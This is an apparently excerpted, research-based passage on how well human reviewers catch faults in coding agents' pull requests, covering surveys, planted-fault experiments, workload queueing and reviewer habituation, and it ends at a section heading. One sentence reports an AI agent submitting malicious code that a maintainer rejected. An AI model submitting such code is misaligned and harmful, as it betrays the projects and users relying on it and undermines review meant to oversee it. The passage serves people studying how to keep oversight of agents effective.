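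For complicated logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect the tests of an AI-authored change, against 52.1% for a human-authored one. They use the tests to investigate the change, but are less willing to accept passing tests as a reason to approve it. Among eight activities ranked by the time people spend on them, running the code was fifth for AI-authored changes and seventh for human-authored ones. Fewer respondents ask for clarification on AI-authored changes (50.0%, against 70.9%), perhaps because they expect less from the answer.

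*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) is a second paper about the same 239 people. Respondents said an AI-authored change is worth their time when it has a limited scope, reasons that fit the project, evidence beyond the CI results, and a person who will answer questions and maintain the code after it's merged.

These are reviewers' own accounts of what they do. The questions placed human-written and agent-written changes side by side, always with the human-written one first, so respondents could see that the researchers were looking for a difference. Respondents may also have been thinking of small, careful changes by colleagues they know and large, careless ones by agents. When asked what convinces them to approve a change, about half gave the same answer for both kinds.

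Evidence about how reviewers behave is less clear. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. GitHub also found, from interviews with developers, that they were as hard on model-written diffs as on any others. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a comparison in which people intervened in a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of human ones, but Zhong, Noei and colleagues counted 11.8% more rounds of human review for AI-generated code. Reviewers may well engage with a smaller share of agents' changes but be stricter with the ones they do engage with.

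### What reviewers comment on

Written comments are a more direct record of what reviewers notice. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, collected 19,450 comments on particular lines in agents' pull requests and used a language model to sort them into 12 themes, which gave usable labels for 19,007. The largest theme, at 38.5%, was whether the code did the right thing, including its logic and features. Simplifying or restructuring the code followed at 14%, then documentation (11.4%), style (10.3%) and requests to undo something (10%). Tests accounted for just over 5%, security for 2.9%, and build and configuration for 2.5%.

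Security and build problems seldom came up, but they were about twice as common among rejected changes as accepted ones. Security was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of accepted ones. For build or configuration, the figures were 3.1% and 1.6%. Comments about documentation were more common among accepted changes, probably because reviewers ask for better documentation once they have decided to take the change. These results fit the advice to look at permissions and build scripts early, since a problem there can be enough to get the change rejected.

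The differences are modest and may not all be real. The model's labels matched those of a single human annotator for 78.6% of the comments in a test sample, and Haider and Zimmermann didn't correct for the number of comparisons. They also had no human-written pull requests to compare with, so the themes may be typical of code review in general.

The comments also come from a small minority of changes. Haider and Zimmermann found them on 3,177 of the 33,596 pull requests in their dataset. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that 90.6% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review comment. Among new features and bug fixes by Codex, the figure was 98.2%. Some of those changes were probably too simple to need a comment, and some reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. The records don't distinguish these cases from ones where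 the reviewer never opened the diff.

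## How many faults human reviewers catch

The colleague in the example finds the error in the login limit, but one example can't show how often real reviewers would. The detection rate measures this as the share of faults in reviewed changes that reviewers find. If last month's changes contained ten faults and reviewers found four, the rate is 40%.

On a live project, the team knows only the faults that reviewers found and those that came to light later, so the share caught in review can look higher than it is. Suppose a change contains ten faults and reviewers find four, a true rate of 40%. If two more have come to light after a month, the rate looks like four in six, or 67%. If another two turn up within the year, it drops to 50%. The last two may sit in code that hardly ever runs, and the team may never hear of them. Fagan's figure of 82% for the program at Aetna may be too high for the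 same reason.

Two reviewers can estimate the total if they read the same changes separately, by a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one finds six faults and the other five, and three faults are on both lists. The first reviewer caught three of the second's five, or 60%. If that holds for all the faults, the first reviewer's six are 60% of the total:

6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10

Together the two reviewers have found eight faults, so about two remain. This estimate is probably too low because some faults are easier to see than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, and a larger overlap lowers the estimated total.

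Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on a list of known bugs. That list can't be used to estimate what share of bugs human reviewers catch, because it contains only bugs that somebody eventually found.

To study how many faults reviewers catch, researchers have mostly counted review comments, compared later defects in code that received more or less review, or planted faults and checked who found them. Of these methods, only planting faults gives a known total from which to calculate the share caught.

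### Counting comments

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Bacchelli and Bird had earlier found a similar share of defect comments, 14%, at the same company.

The title is stronger than these figures can support, because the 15% is a share of comments, not of faults. A reviewer who stopped commenting on variable names would raise the percentage without finding any more faults. Monperrus cites the paper as evidence that human reviewers are unreliable at catching deep logical bugs. That may well be true, but counting comments doesn't establish it.

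Counting fixes is slightly better than counting comments, since authors ignore some comments. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* concludes that most problems fixed during review affect how easily developers can change the code later, and that reviewers' feedback prompts most of the fixes. Reviewers evidently improve the code, but counting fixes doesn't measure how many faults they miss.

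It is harder to tell which comments are review when an agent wrote the pull request. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests and found recorded review activity on 12,975. Other agents alone reviewed 59% of those, people alone reviewed 10%, and both reviewed 31%. Of the people's comments, 28% steered the agent instead of assessing its code. A comment like "Fix the failing test" may come from someone who read the whole diff or from someone who only saw that a test had failed.

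### Comparing later defects

If review catches faults, well-reviewed code should have fewer defects after release. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, using the open-source projects Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component, they measured coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed) and participation (which includes whether reviewers discussed the changes). They estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five.

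The missing review may not have caused the defects, because a component that nobody wants to review may also be one that nobody wants to test. McIntosh and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the size and complexity of the code, but the result seems to depend on how researchers adjust for them. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, reanalysed the Qt data and added data from Google's Chrome. The apparent effect of review changed greatly depending on which other variables the models included, and models that left out review explained the defects as well or better. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, which would link missing discussion to defects even if discussion prevented none.

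*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared agents' and people's code, using only merged pull requests. It identified later bug fixes and traced each bug to the change that introduced it. Changes made with agents were not associated with a higher risk of defects, and the paper suggests that they may become less prone to bugs as a project matures.

This result is encouraging about the merged code, but it doesn't show what review contributed, because all the changes had passed whatever review their projects required. Agents may have written sound code that people barely read, or poor code that people corrected before the merge.

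### Planting faults in human-written code

Two of the experiments described earlier, both with short changes, also give detection rates. In the study by di Biase and colleagues, 28 people each looked for three planted faults and made 37 of 84 possible detections (44%). In the study by Fregnan and colleagues, 52 of 106 people (49%) noticed a condition that read `> 2` where it should have read `>= 2`.

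Security faults are harder to catch, because code with a vulnerability usually works as its users expect. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The developers knew they were looking for security problems, but none found all seven. More experienced developers didn't do reliably better, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more false ones.

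Reviewers who aren't looking for security problems often miss them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, code that didn't check its input properly, so an attacker could enter text that the program would treat as a command. The researchers then told those who had missed the vulnerability that one existed and let them look again. Many then found it, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still didn't.

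The people who found it only after the warning already knew enough to find it. Similarly, in the later checklist experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, asking people to look for security problems made them eight times more likely to find them. A detection rate therefore depends on what the reviewer is asked to look for, as well as on the reviewer and the code. A request can't replace knowledge of the problem, though, as 60 people missed it both before and after the warning.

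Most experiments that measure how many faults reviewers catch are small, so their results are imprecise. The earlier studies listed in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) include one with 11 practitioners and students, one with 18 students, and one in which 183 students did five reviews each. If half of 30 reviewers find a fault, the true rate could plausibly be from about 32% to 68%. With 11 reviewers, the range is roughly 20% to 80%.

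Researchers also tend to choose moderately difficult faults, because a fault that everyone or no one finds can't show whether reading order or change size matters. Rates near half are partly a result of this choice, so the agreement between 44% and 49% is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Code that reviewers believe an AI wrote

A reviewer might read an agent's code more critically than a colleague's, or trust it more because it looks tidy. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the experiment with 385 developers mentioned earlier. Each developer reviewed a change that included a suggested revision, of the kind a GitHub user can accept with one click. The experiment varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the label named a person or an AI as the source, and whether the revision was correct.

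People accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. The evidence did not show that the label had an effect or that it changed the effect of complexity.

Labels may still matter, since an effect may have been too small to detect. In an older experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, 37 students accepted pull requests labelled as machine-written slightly less often than those labelled as human-written. The machine was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models. The lower acceptance rate doesn't show that the students found more faults, since a reviewer who distrusts machines will also reject correct code.

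An experiment with real AI-written faults found the opposite of what Singh and colleagues found. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people three small Java programs: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. GitHub's Copilot had written parts of each, from prompts the researchers chose because they produced errors, and the code contained 12 bugs. One bug set the colour of a lion's feathers instead of its fur. The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its source.

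Participants who were told that a model had written the code repaired 57.7% of the bugs on average, against 44.6% for those who weren't told (p = 0.04). The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. Of the 14 participants who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised a model wrote the code.

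Differences between the tasks could explain why knowing the source helped here and not in the larger experiment. Tang's participants had 20 minutes per program and could run it, so they could search further if they were suspicious. A person deciding on one suggested revision has less to search. With only 14 people in each group, chance is also a reasonable explanation.

The rates in Tang's experiment measure the share of bugs that participants repaired, and the share they noticed was probably higher. Participants also knew that their task was to check and repair the code, which a hurried reviewer can forget.

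### Faults in a working agent's output

The study closest to everyday work with agents is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a defect that failed the pre-merge checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they typed and clicked, and how confident they felt.

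Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects, often while highly confident. Many did put work into the review, but some made general checks that had little to do with the task, and others never ran anything that could have exposed the defect. Some misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them.

In interviews before the experiment, 12 regular users of AI also described checking its work mainly when something had visibly failed. One said they don't look at much of what an agent does "unless it is not working". Another remembered becoming careful again only after a model cited an article that didn't exist.

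This suggests that automated checks can falsely reassure reviewers. Teams are still right to run them first, since they remove many faults with little effort. But the remaining faults are ones that no check flags, so the reviewer sees only passing checks and the code looks correct. With the login limit, the reviewer sees that every test has passed just before reading the test that expects the wrong number of attempts.

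Confidence was also a poor guide to security in an experiment with 47 people that Rahman and colleagues cite. Participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. They were writing code, not reviewing it, but a developer who approves an agent's edits does some of both.

### Whether agents make different mistakes

Even a precise catch rate for human-written code might not apply to an agent's code if the faults differ. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) used automated analysers to compare more than 500,000 samples in Python and Java. Code from the three models was simpler and more repetitive than human-written code. It also had more unused parts, more leftover debugging code and more high-risk security faults, such as passwords written directly into the program. The human-written code had a more complicated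 structure and more maintainability problems.

These differences could raise or lower the detection rate. If complexity makes people accept wrong code, simpler code should be easier to review. A reviewer who is looking for a password in the source can also recognise one easily. But the models in this comparison wrote single functions from a short description, whereas an agent may change a dozen files that depend on each other. Nobody ran the code, and the analysers could report only the patterns they had rules for.

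*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies and describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers. Respondents found syntax errors easy to diagnose but had more trouble with misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases, mistakes that human developers also make. Because automated checks remove syntax errors first, the faults that reach the reviewer of an agent's pull request are harder to diagnose, on average, than those in an experiment with untested code.

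### When the author wants the fault to get through

The faults in all these experiments were either accidental or chosen by researchers who did not otherwise try to deceive the reviewer. Someone who wants to get harmful code into a project can choose a fault that is hard to spot, describe the change misleadingly, and try again if the attempt fails.

In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether Linux kernel maintainers would catch deliberately faulty patches. Under false names, they sent small patches that appeared to fix minor problems but would have made the kernel use memory it had already released, a fault that attackers can sometimes exploit. They presented the results as proof that such patches can get past review. When the kernel's developers discovered the extent of the experiment in 2021, they banned contributions from the university. The Linux Foundation's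 Technical Advisory Board investigated and concluded instead that developers had rejected or ignored all the invalid patches.

The experiment involved too few patches to give a useful catch rate, whichever account is correct. Reviewers who miss half of such patches would still stop four in a row about one time in 16.

The aftermath is more informative about ordinary review. Kernel developers re-reviewed 435 earlier commits from the university, nearly all of them submitted in good faith. They judged 349 correct. Another 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 had been wrong until a later commit fixed them. The original review had let through at least 64 faulty commits, or 15% of the total. The share of faults that reviewers caught is unknown, because nobody counted the faulty patches they had stopped. But the second review found 39 faulty commits still in the kernel, and it differed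 from the first mainly in that reviewers now had a reason to be suspicious.

Code review could not have caught every part of the backdoor in xz Utils, a compression program included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on the project for about two years, became a maintainer, and released two versions containing the backdoor in February and March 2024. On some systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the usual program for remote login to servers.

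Most of the harmful code was in the repository, inside two files that looked like test data for the decompressor. Such files contain compressed data instead of readable lines, so a diff normally shows only that they have changed. The script that unpacked the code during the build was not in the repository, so someone could have read every commit without seeing the step that activated the backdoor. Jia Tan had added the script to the release archive, the bundle of files from which Linux distributions build the program.

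Another piece of sabotage was visible in a build script, where a single full stop made a small test program fail to compile, so the build left out a security sandbox. Nobody objected to it before the release. As a maintainer, Jia Tan could also commit changes without anyone else's approval.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because SSH logins on his test machine were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He investigated how the program behaved before he read the code that caused it.

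The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that a maintainer had rejected malicious code submitted by an AI agent. This shows that a human reviewer can catch such code, but one case doesn't establish how often reviewers do, because similar code that another maintainer merged without noticing would not have been reported yet.

### Where each rate applies

No study has measured how often experienced reviewers find silent faults in a current agent's pull requests on a project they know. The available results apply to narrower situations:

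| Result | What it can reasonably stand for | Where it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| About 15% of comments concern defects (Czerwonka and colleagues) | How reviewers at Microsoft used their comments | The share of faults that reviewers find |
| Up to two or five more defects with weak review (McIntosh and colleagues) | A possible warning sign in large open-source projects | The effect of adding a reviewer to one change |
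| 44% and 49% of planted faults found (di Biase and colleagues, Fregnan and colleagues) | Short, unfamiliar changes with the fault visible in the diff | Large changes, or faults that depend on code elsewhere |
| 41% missed a vulnerability even after a warning (Braz and colleagues) | Developers looking for one common kind of security fault | Security specialists, or other vulnerabilities |
| No supported effect of an AI label (Singh and colleagues) | Decisions about one suggested revision | Whether agents' own faults are harder to see |
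| 44.6% and 57.7% of bugs repaired (Tang and colleagues) | Mostly students debugging small programs by an older model | A yes-or-no decision on a pull request |
| Silent defects often missed (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Users checking their own agent's work after the checks pass | A second reviewer who knows the project |

None of these rates applies to deliberate sabotage, where the author picks the fault and can hide part of it outside the diff.

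The 60-line login limit change mostly resembles those in the experiments with short changes. Its fault is a wrong comparison much like the one that 49% of Fregnan's participants noticed. Its reviewer has some advantages over those participants, including knowledge of the project and a clear statement of what the shop wants. But the change also comes with a test that confirms the mistake and a description that hides it. About an even chance of the reviewer finding the fault is a reasonable guess, though the true figure could be much higher or lower.

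## When changes are too large or too many to read

A reviewer has an even chance of finding the fault in the login limit only if they read the change. When agents produce more changes than a team can read, reviewers have to leave some waiting, skim some or approve some unread.

### How much one person can read

Suppose one of the shop's developers reads 300 changed lines an hour and reviews for eight hours a week, for a total of 2,400 lines. That speed is twice the rate of Fagan's inspections but below the maximum of 400 to 500 lines an hour in the article on the Cisco study. Eight hours is also realistic, since the median respondent in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported six to ten.

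How many changes the developer can review depends on their size. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a software company where the median pull request labelled as AI-authored had 66 changed lines. Twenty-five pull requests of that size come to 1,650 lines, or 69% of the developer's capacity, and a hundred come to 6,600 lines, or 275%. To review a hundred in eight hours, the developer would have to read 825 lines an hour, well above the Cisco article's maximum.

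The median size of a change understates the work of reviewing. In April 2026, the average developer at that company changed 12,505 lines in about 43 pull requests, or roughly 288 lines each. The median was only 61 lines, but about one pull request in seven had 500 lines or more, which raised the average. Twenty-five changes averaging 288 lines would take the shop's developer three weeks to review. Reviewers can skim some of those lines, such as generated files, but a team planning its review time should start from the average size of its changes.

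### Why delays grow before the week is full

A reviewer who is 90% busy can still read everything, but changes wait much longer than they do for one who is 70% busy. The simplest formula from queueing theory shows why:

average delay = time to review one change ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

The delay here is the time from a change's arrival until the reviewer finishes it. A change of 66 lines takes 13.2 minutes to read. At 25 changes a week, reading fills 68.75% of the developer's reviewing time, so the average delay is 13.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6875), or 42 minutes of reviewing time. The developer spends only a fifth of a 40-hour week on review, so this takes about three and a half working hours.

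| Changes a week | Share of capacity | Average delay in working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 69% | 3.5 |
| 29 | 80% | 5.4 |
| 33 | 91% | 12 |
| 35 | 96% | 29 |
| 100 | 275% | Keeps growing |

Going from 25 changes a week to 35 adds 40% to the work but makes the delay eight times longer, because changes arrive irregularly. If none arrive on Monday, the developer can't save the unused hour for Thursday, when eight arrive at once. The developer can clear that backlog only with spare review time, which is 31% of the total at 25 changes a week but less than 4% at 35.

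The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary widely and that one person takes the changes in order. Delays are shorter when several reviewers share a queue, but they still rise steeply near full capacity. Very large changes make the delays worse. The agent's first attempt at the login limit had 1,150 lines. It would take almost four hours to read, and every change behind it would have to wait.

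At a hundred changes a week, the backlog would grow by about 64 every week. No team lets that go on for long, so eventually either the reviewers read faster or the team merges changes nobody has reviewed.

### A company that tripled its pull requests

He et al. observed such a case at a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

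He and colleagues measured the tools' effect by comparing each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. A developer's output rose by about 12% at first and kept rising with use, to about 46% above the earlier level by April 2026 in the main estimate. The company-wide figures on review have no such comparison group, so other events at the company may have contributed to the changes they show.

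Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

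Percentages hide how much work people still did. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026, and they divide roughly like this:

| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, so they hadn't stopped reviewing. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without commenting. Changes that no person reviewed increased the most, to about nine times as many as before.

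At least at first, delays followed the pattern the queueing formula predicts. In early 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more and more of them skipped substantive review. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically after AI review.

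As human review declined, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author was no more likely to open a pull request to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a feature. These findings make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

But a count of reverts leaves out most of what a reviewer is supposed to catch. Someone has to notice a fault before they can revert the change that caused it, and a login limit that allows six guesses instead of five could go unnoticed for years. Anyone who does notice will probably change one character in a new commit instead of reverting the old one. The count also leaves out code that works but is hard to maintain.

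Reverts can also become a smaller share of pull requests while their number rises. Reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times the earlier level, while all pull requests per developer grew to 1.8 times. Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

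### Slower reviews at other companies

Few companies triple their output, but a small increase can also slow review. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 software firms, using 300 million records of commits, pull requests and other work from 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which analyses how engineering teams work. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* reports that the study compared firms before and after they adopted AI tools, which they did at different times. He and colleagues used a similar design.

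After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests, but they didn't complete significantly more of the features and tasks in their planning software. The average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to Hale (2026) in *AI agents are great at writing new code*. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that one senior engineer told the researchers there is only ever one bottleneck, and faster coding moves it elsewhere.

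The firms also gave more people review work. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the share of employees who review code rose by 14%, with no significant change in total employment. Pull requests per reviewer therefore grew by only about 8%. In the queueing formula, that increase would take a reviewer from 80% of capacity to 86% and lengthen the average delay by 46%. The 80% is an assumption, and larger changes and extra revisions also take time, so this calculation doesn't explain the measured 49%, but it shows that a small increase in load can lengthen delays by about that much.

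Reviewers at these firms seem to have become stricter. The share of pull requests they sent back for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. AI reviewers may have written many of the extra comments, since they accounted for 23% of all review comments by March 2026. If they had written none before, human comments per pull request would have risen by only about 4%. Still, the increase in returned pull requests suggests that reviewers can keep their standards when their workload grows by 8%, but not when it doubles.

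Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that human bottlenecks weaken the gains from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, more of one would be useless without more of the other. Their estimate isn't far from that, so faster coding adds little unless people also speed up the rest of the work, of which review is only a part.

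ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* cites data on 2.7 million pull requests from LinearB, which sells software for managing development teams. In that data, pull requests from agents wait more than five times as long for review as others. He et al. found that AI-authored pull requests waited only about 15% longer for a first human response, after controlling for the author, the month and the size of the change. Ownership probably explains part of the difference between the two findings. At the company He et al. studied, a developer submitted the AI-authored change and could ask a colleague to look at it. When agents work on their own, there may be nobody to do this, according to ETN.

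### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues conducted 24 interviews with reviewers and a survey that received 2,590 responses. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 47% said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. This was more common than before AI-assisted writing according to 60%, and less common according to 13%. Keeping up with the number of reviews had become harder for 56% and easier for 22%.

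In the survey, 35% of respondents said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time, and 41% said they felt pressure to go faster at least that often. One interviewee said of code authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." More than half of respondents found review more draining than before. However, people with long review queues may have been more willing to answer a survey about review.

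AI tools didn't obviously solve the problem of keeping up with reviews. Most respondents said that AI had made their own reviews faster (68%) and better (78%). But those who used it for review reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with the longest queues are the first to try such tools. Faster reviews also help little if the number of changes grows just as quickly.

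Respondents could name the two most helpful of the strategies they had used or seen. The most popular, chosen by 27%, was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, by hand or with an AI tool. When authors do this by hand, the amount of code a team can read grows with the number of authors. If ten developers each produce 25 changes of 66 lines a week, one colleague can't read all 250, but each author can read their own 25 in five and a half hours. Only 11% chose blocking pull requests above a certain size, though just 18% had seen it tried. Nobody measured whether any of these strategies led reviewers to catch more faults.

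### Habituation or justified trust

Even reviewers with enough time may check less carefully after dozens of changes from an agent, much as people stop reading permission prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on open-source projects in 2025. The reviews came from 400 people, who had each done at least ten.

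Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the pull requests in their first tenth and 42.4% in their last, while the share for which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Their comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second half of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so and 20% didn't change.

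The results could reflect habituation, in which people check less because nothing has gone wrong so far. They could also reflect justified trust, since reviewers should approve more code if the agents have improved. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits better, but they had no measure of the code's quality and don't rule out that it improved.

Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would have kept inspecting its code as closely as before. But if an agent makes fewer mistakes, even a reviewer who reads every line will approve more and comment less.

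The other checks have a similar weakness. In the same projects, approval of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers therefore weren't becoming more lenient in general. But better agents would produce the same divergence, and the developers of all four main agents updated them that year. Yu and colleagues also estimated whether each reviewer's approvals followed the number of earlier reviews or the date, and the number of reviews seemed to matter more. The two are hard to separate for one person, because they increase together and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews.

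One result points to workload instead. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Most of that time was probably spent waiting, which would fit a growing queue, but the timestamps don't separate waiting from reading.

Habituation and justified trust may both lead reviewers to check less carefully, and a reviewer can't easily tell which one applies to them. A reviewer who checks less carefully finds fewer faults, which then looks like a good reason to trust the agent. To tell the two apart, a team needs to know about faults the reviewer missed.

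### Comments that aren't review

Counting comments or reviewed pull requests may be a poor way for teams to tell whether people are still checking the code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma and colleagues found visible human activity on only 16% of the ag
 pull requests they examined. Their method treats a silent approval as no review, so people may have read some of the others.

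The figure is about as low for code written by people. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of those from agents and 30.8% of those from people. Their comments differed, though. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an agent, compared with less than 2% on human-written ones. Another 9% of human comments on agents' pull requests, and 5% on human-written ones, were commands to other automated tools, for example to rerun the tests.

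Without these, people left about 0.43 comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. Both figures overstate the amount of review because they still include remarks like "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Counting every human comment would make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Warning signs in the review records

A team can get some warning from records it already has. Silent approvals are the easiest to count, but the trend can depend on the denominator. At the company that He and colleagues studied, silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests but rose from 56% to 69% of those that a person reviewed. The second measure shows the decline in commenting more clearly. The team should also count an approval as silent if its only comment is "LGTM" or an instruction to an agent. A silent approval may still follow a careful reading, especially of a small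 change, so a rising share is only a reason to look closer.

Time per line can show that a reviewer can't have read the changes they approved. Someone who approves three changes of 400 lines within five minutes is reviewing 14,400 lines an hour. The time from opening a pull request to approving it doesn't work for this check because it includes the wait before review. In the study by Yu and colleagues, that time more than tripled while comments fell. A better measure starts when the reviewer opens the diff, if the review tool records that. Even then, a long time proves little, since the reviewer may have left the diff open without reading it.

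Yu and colleagues suggest flagging long runs of approvals by one reviewer so that a second person can check some of the changes. Whether a run is suspiciously long depends on how often that reviewer normally approves. If each decision is independent, a reviewer who approves 90% of changes has a 35% chance of approving any given ten in a row. For a reviewer who approves 42%, the chance is about one in 6,000. The second person should look for faults in the code, because a long run may just mean that the changes were good.

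All of these measures are easy to manipulate. Reviewers who know their manager is watching can add a meaningless comment, leave the diff open or send back a change now and then. The records are safer for finding reviews that need a second look than for rating staff.

### Planting faults

A team can measure how many faults its reviewers catch by deliberately adding some to the review queue. An organiser adds a fault to a realistic change and submits the change for review like any other. After the reviewer decides, the organiser reveals the fault and withdraws the change before it can merge.

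The results are meaningful only if the fault passes the automated checks, because a failed check would give the reviewer a warning that real silent faults don't. The wrong comparison in the login limit is a suitable fault, together with the test that confirms it. Bugs that have got past the team's reviews are a good source of others. Only the organiser should be able to merge these changes, and automatic merging has to be off for them, or an approval could send the fault to customers.

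Reviewers should agree to the exercise beforehand and know that planted faults will appear, but not when. The Linux maintainers who received faulty patches from the University of Minnesota had no such warning. Knowing about the exercise may make reviewers more careful than usual, so the measured detection rate is likely to be somewhat too high.

Suppose the shop plants 20 faults over three months and its reviewers catch nine. The detection rate is 45%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 66%. The reviewers may miss anywhere between a third and three quarters of faults, but they almost certainly don't catch 80%. If they caught 36 of 80, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 35% and 56%. Small samples also make progress hard to detect. If reviewers catch 13 of 20 in the next three months, the rise from 45% to 65% could easily be chance.

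A rough rate is still useful. If reviewers also found 18 real faults in those first three months, and real faults are as hard to find as the planted ones, the changes contained about 18 ÷ 0.45, or 40, and 22 got through. Given the interval, the number missed could be anywhere from 9 to 51. That is imprecise, but the shop learns more from it than from the 18 faults it already knew about. Reviewers need less than four and a half hours to read 20 changes of 66 lines, though the organiser will probably spend longer preparing them.

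Planted faults can also help distinguish habituation from justified trust. If a reviewer approves more of an agent's changes than they did six months ago but still catches the same share of equally difficult planted faults, their checking hasn't weakened. If they catch a smaller share, their checking has weakened, even if the agent's code has improved.

The shop could also plant ten of the faults in quiet weeks and ten in busy ones. If reviewers caught seven of the first ten and two of the others, the overall rate would still be 45%, but that average would hide the likely cause, which is that reviewers had too much to read in busy weeks. With such small groups the difference might be chance (p = 0.07), so the shop should repeat the test. If the result held up, reviewers would need fewer changes to read, and a reminder to be more careful wouldn't help much.

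## Deciding which changes a person need not read

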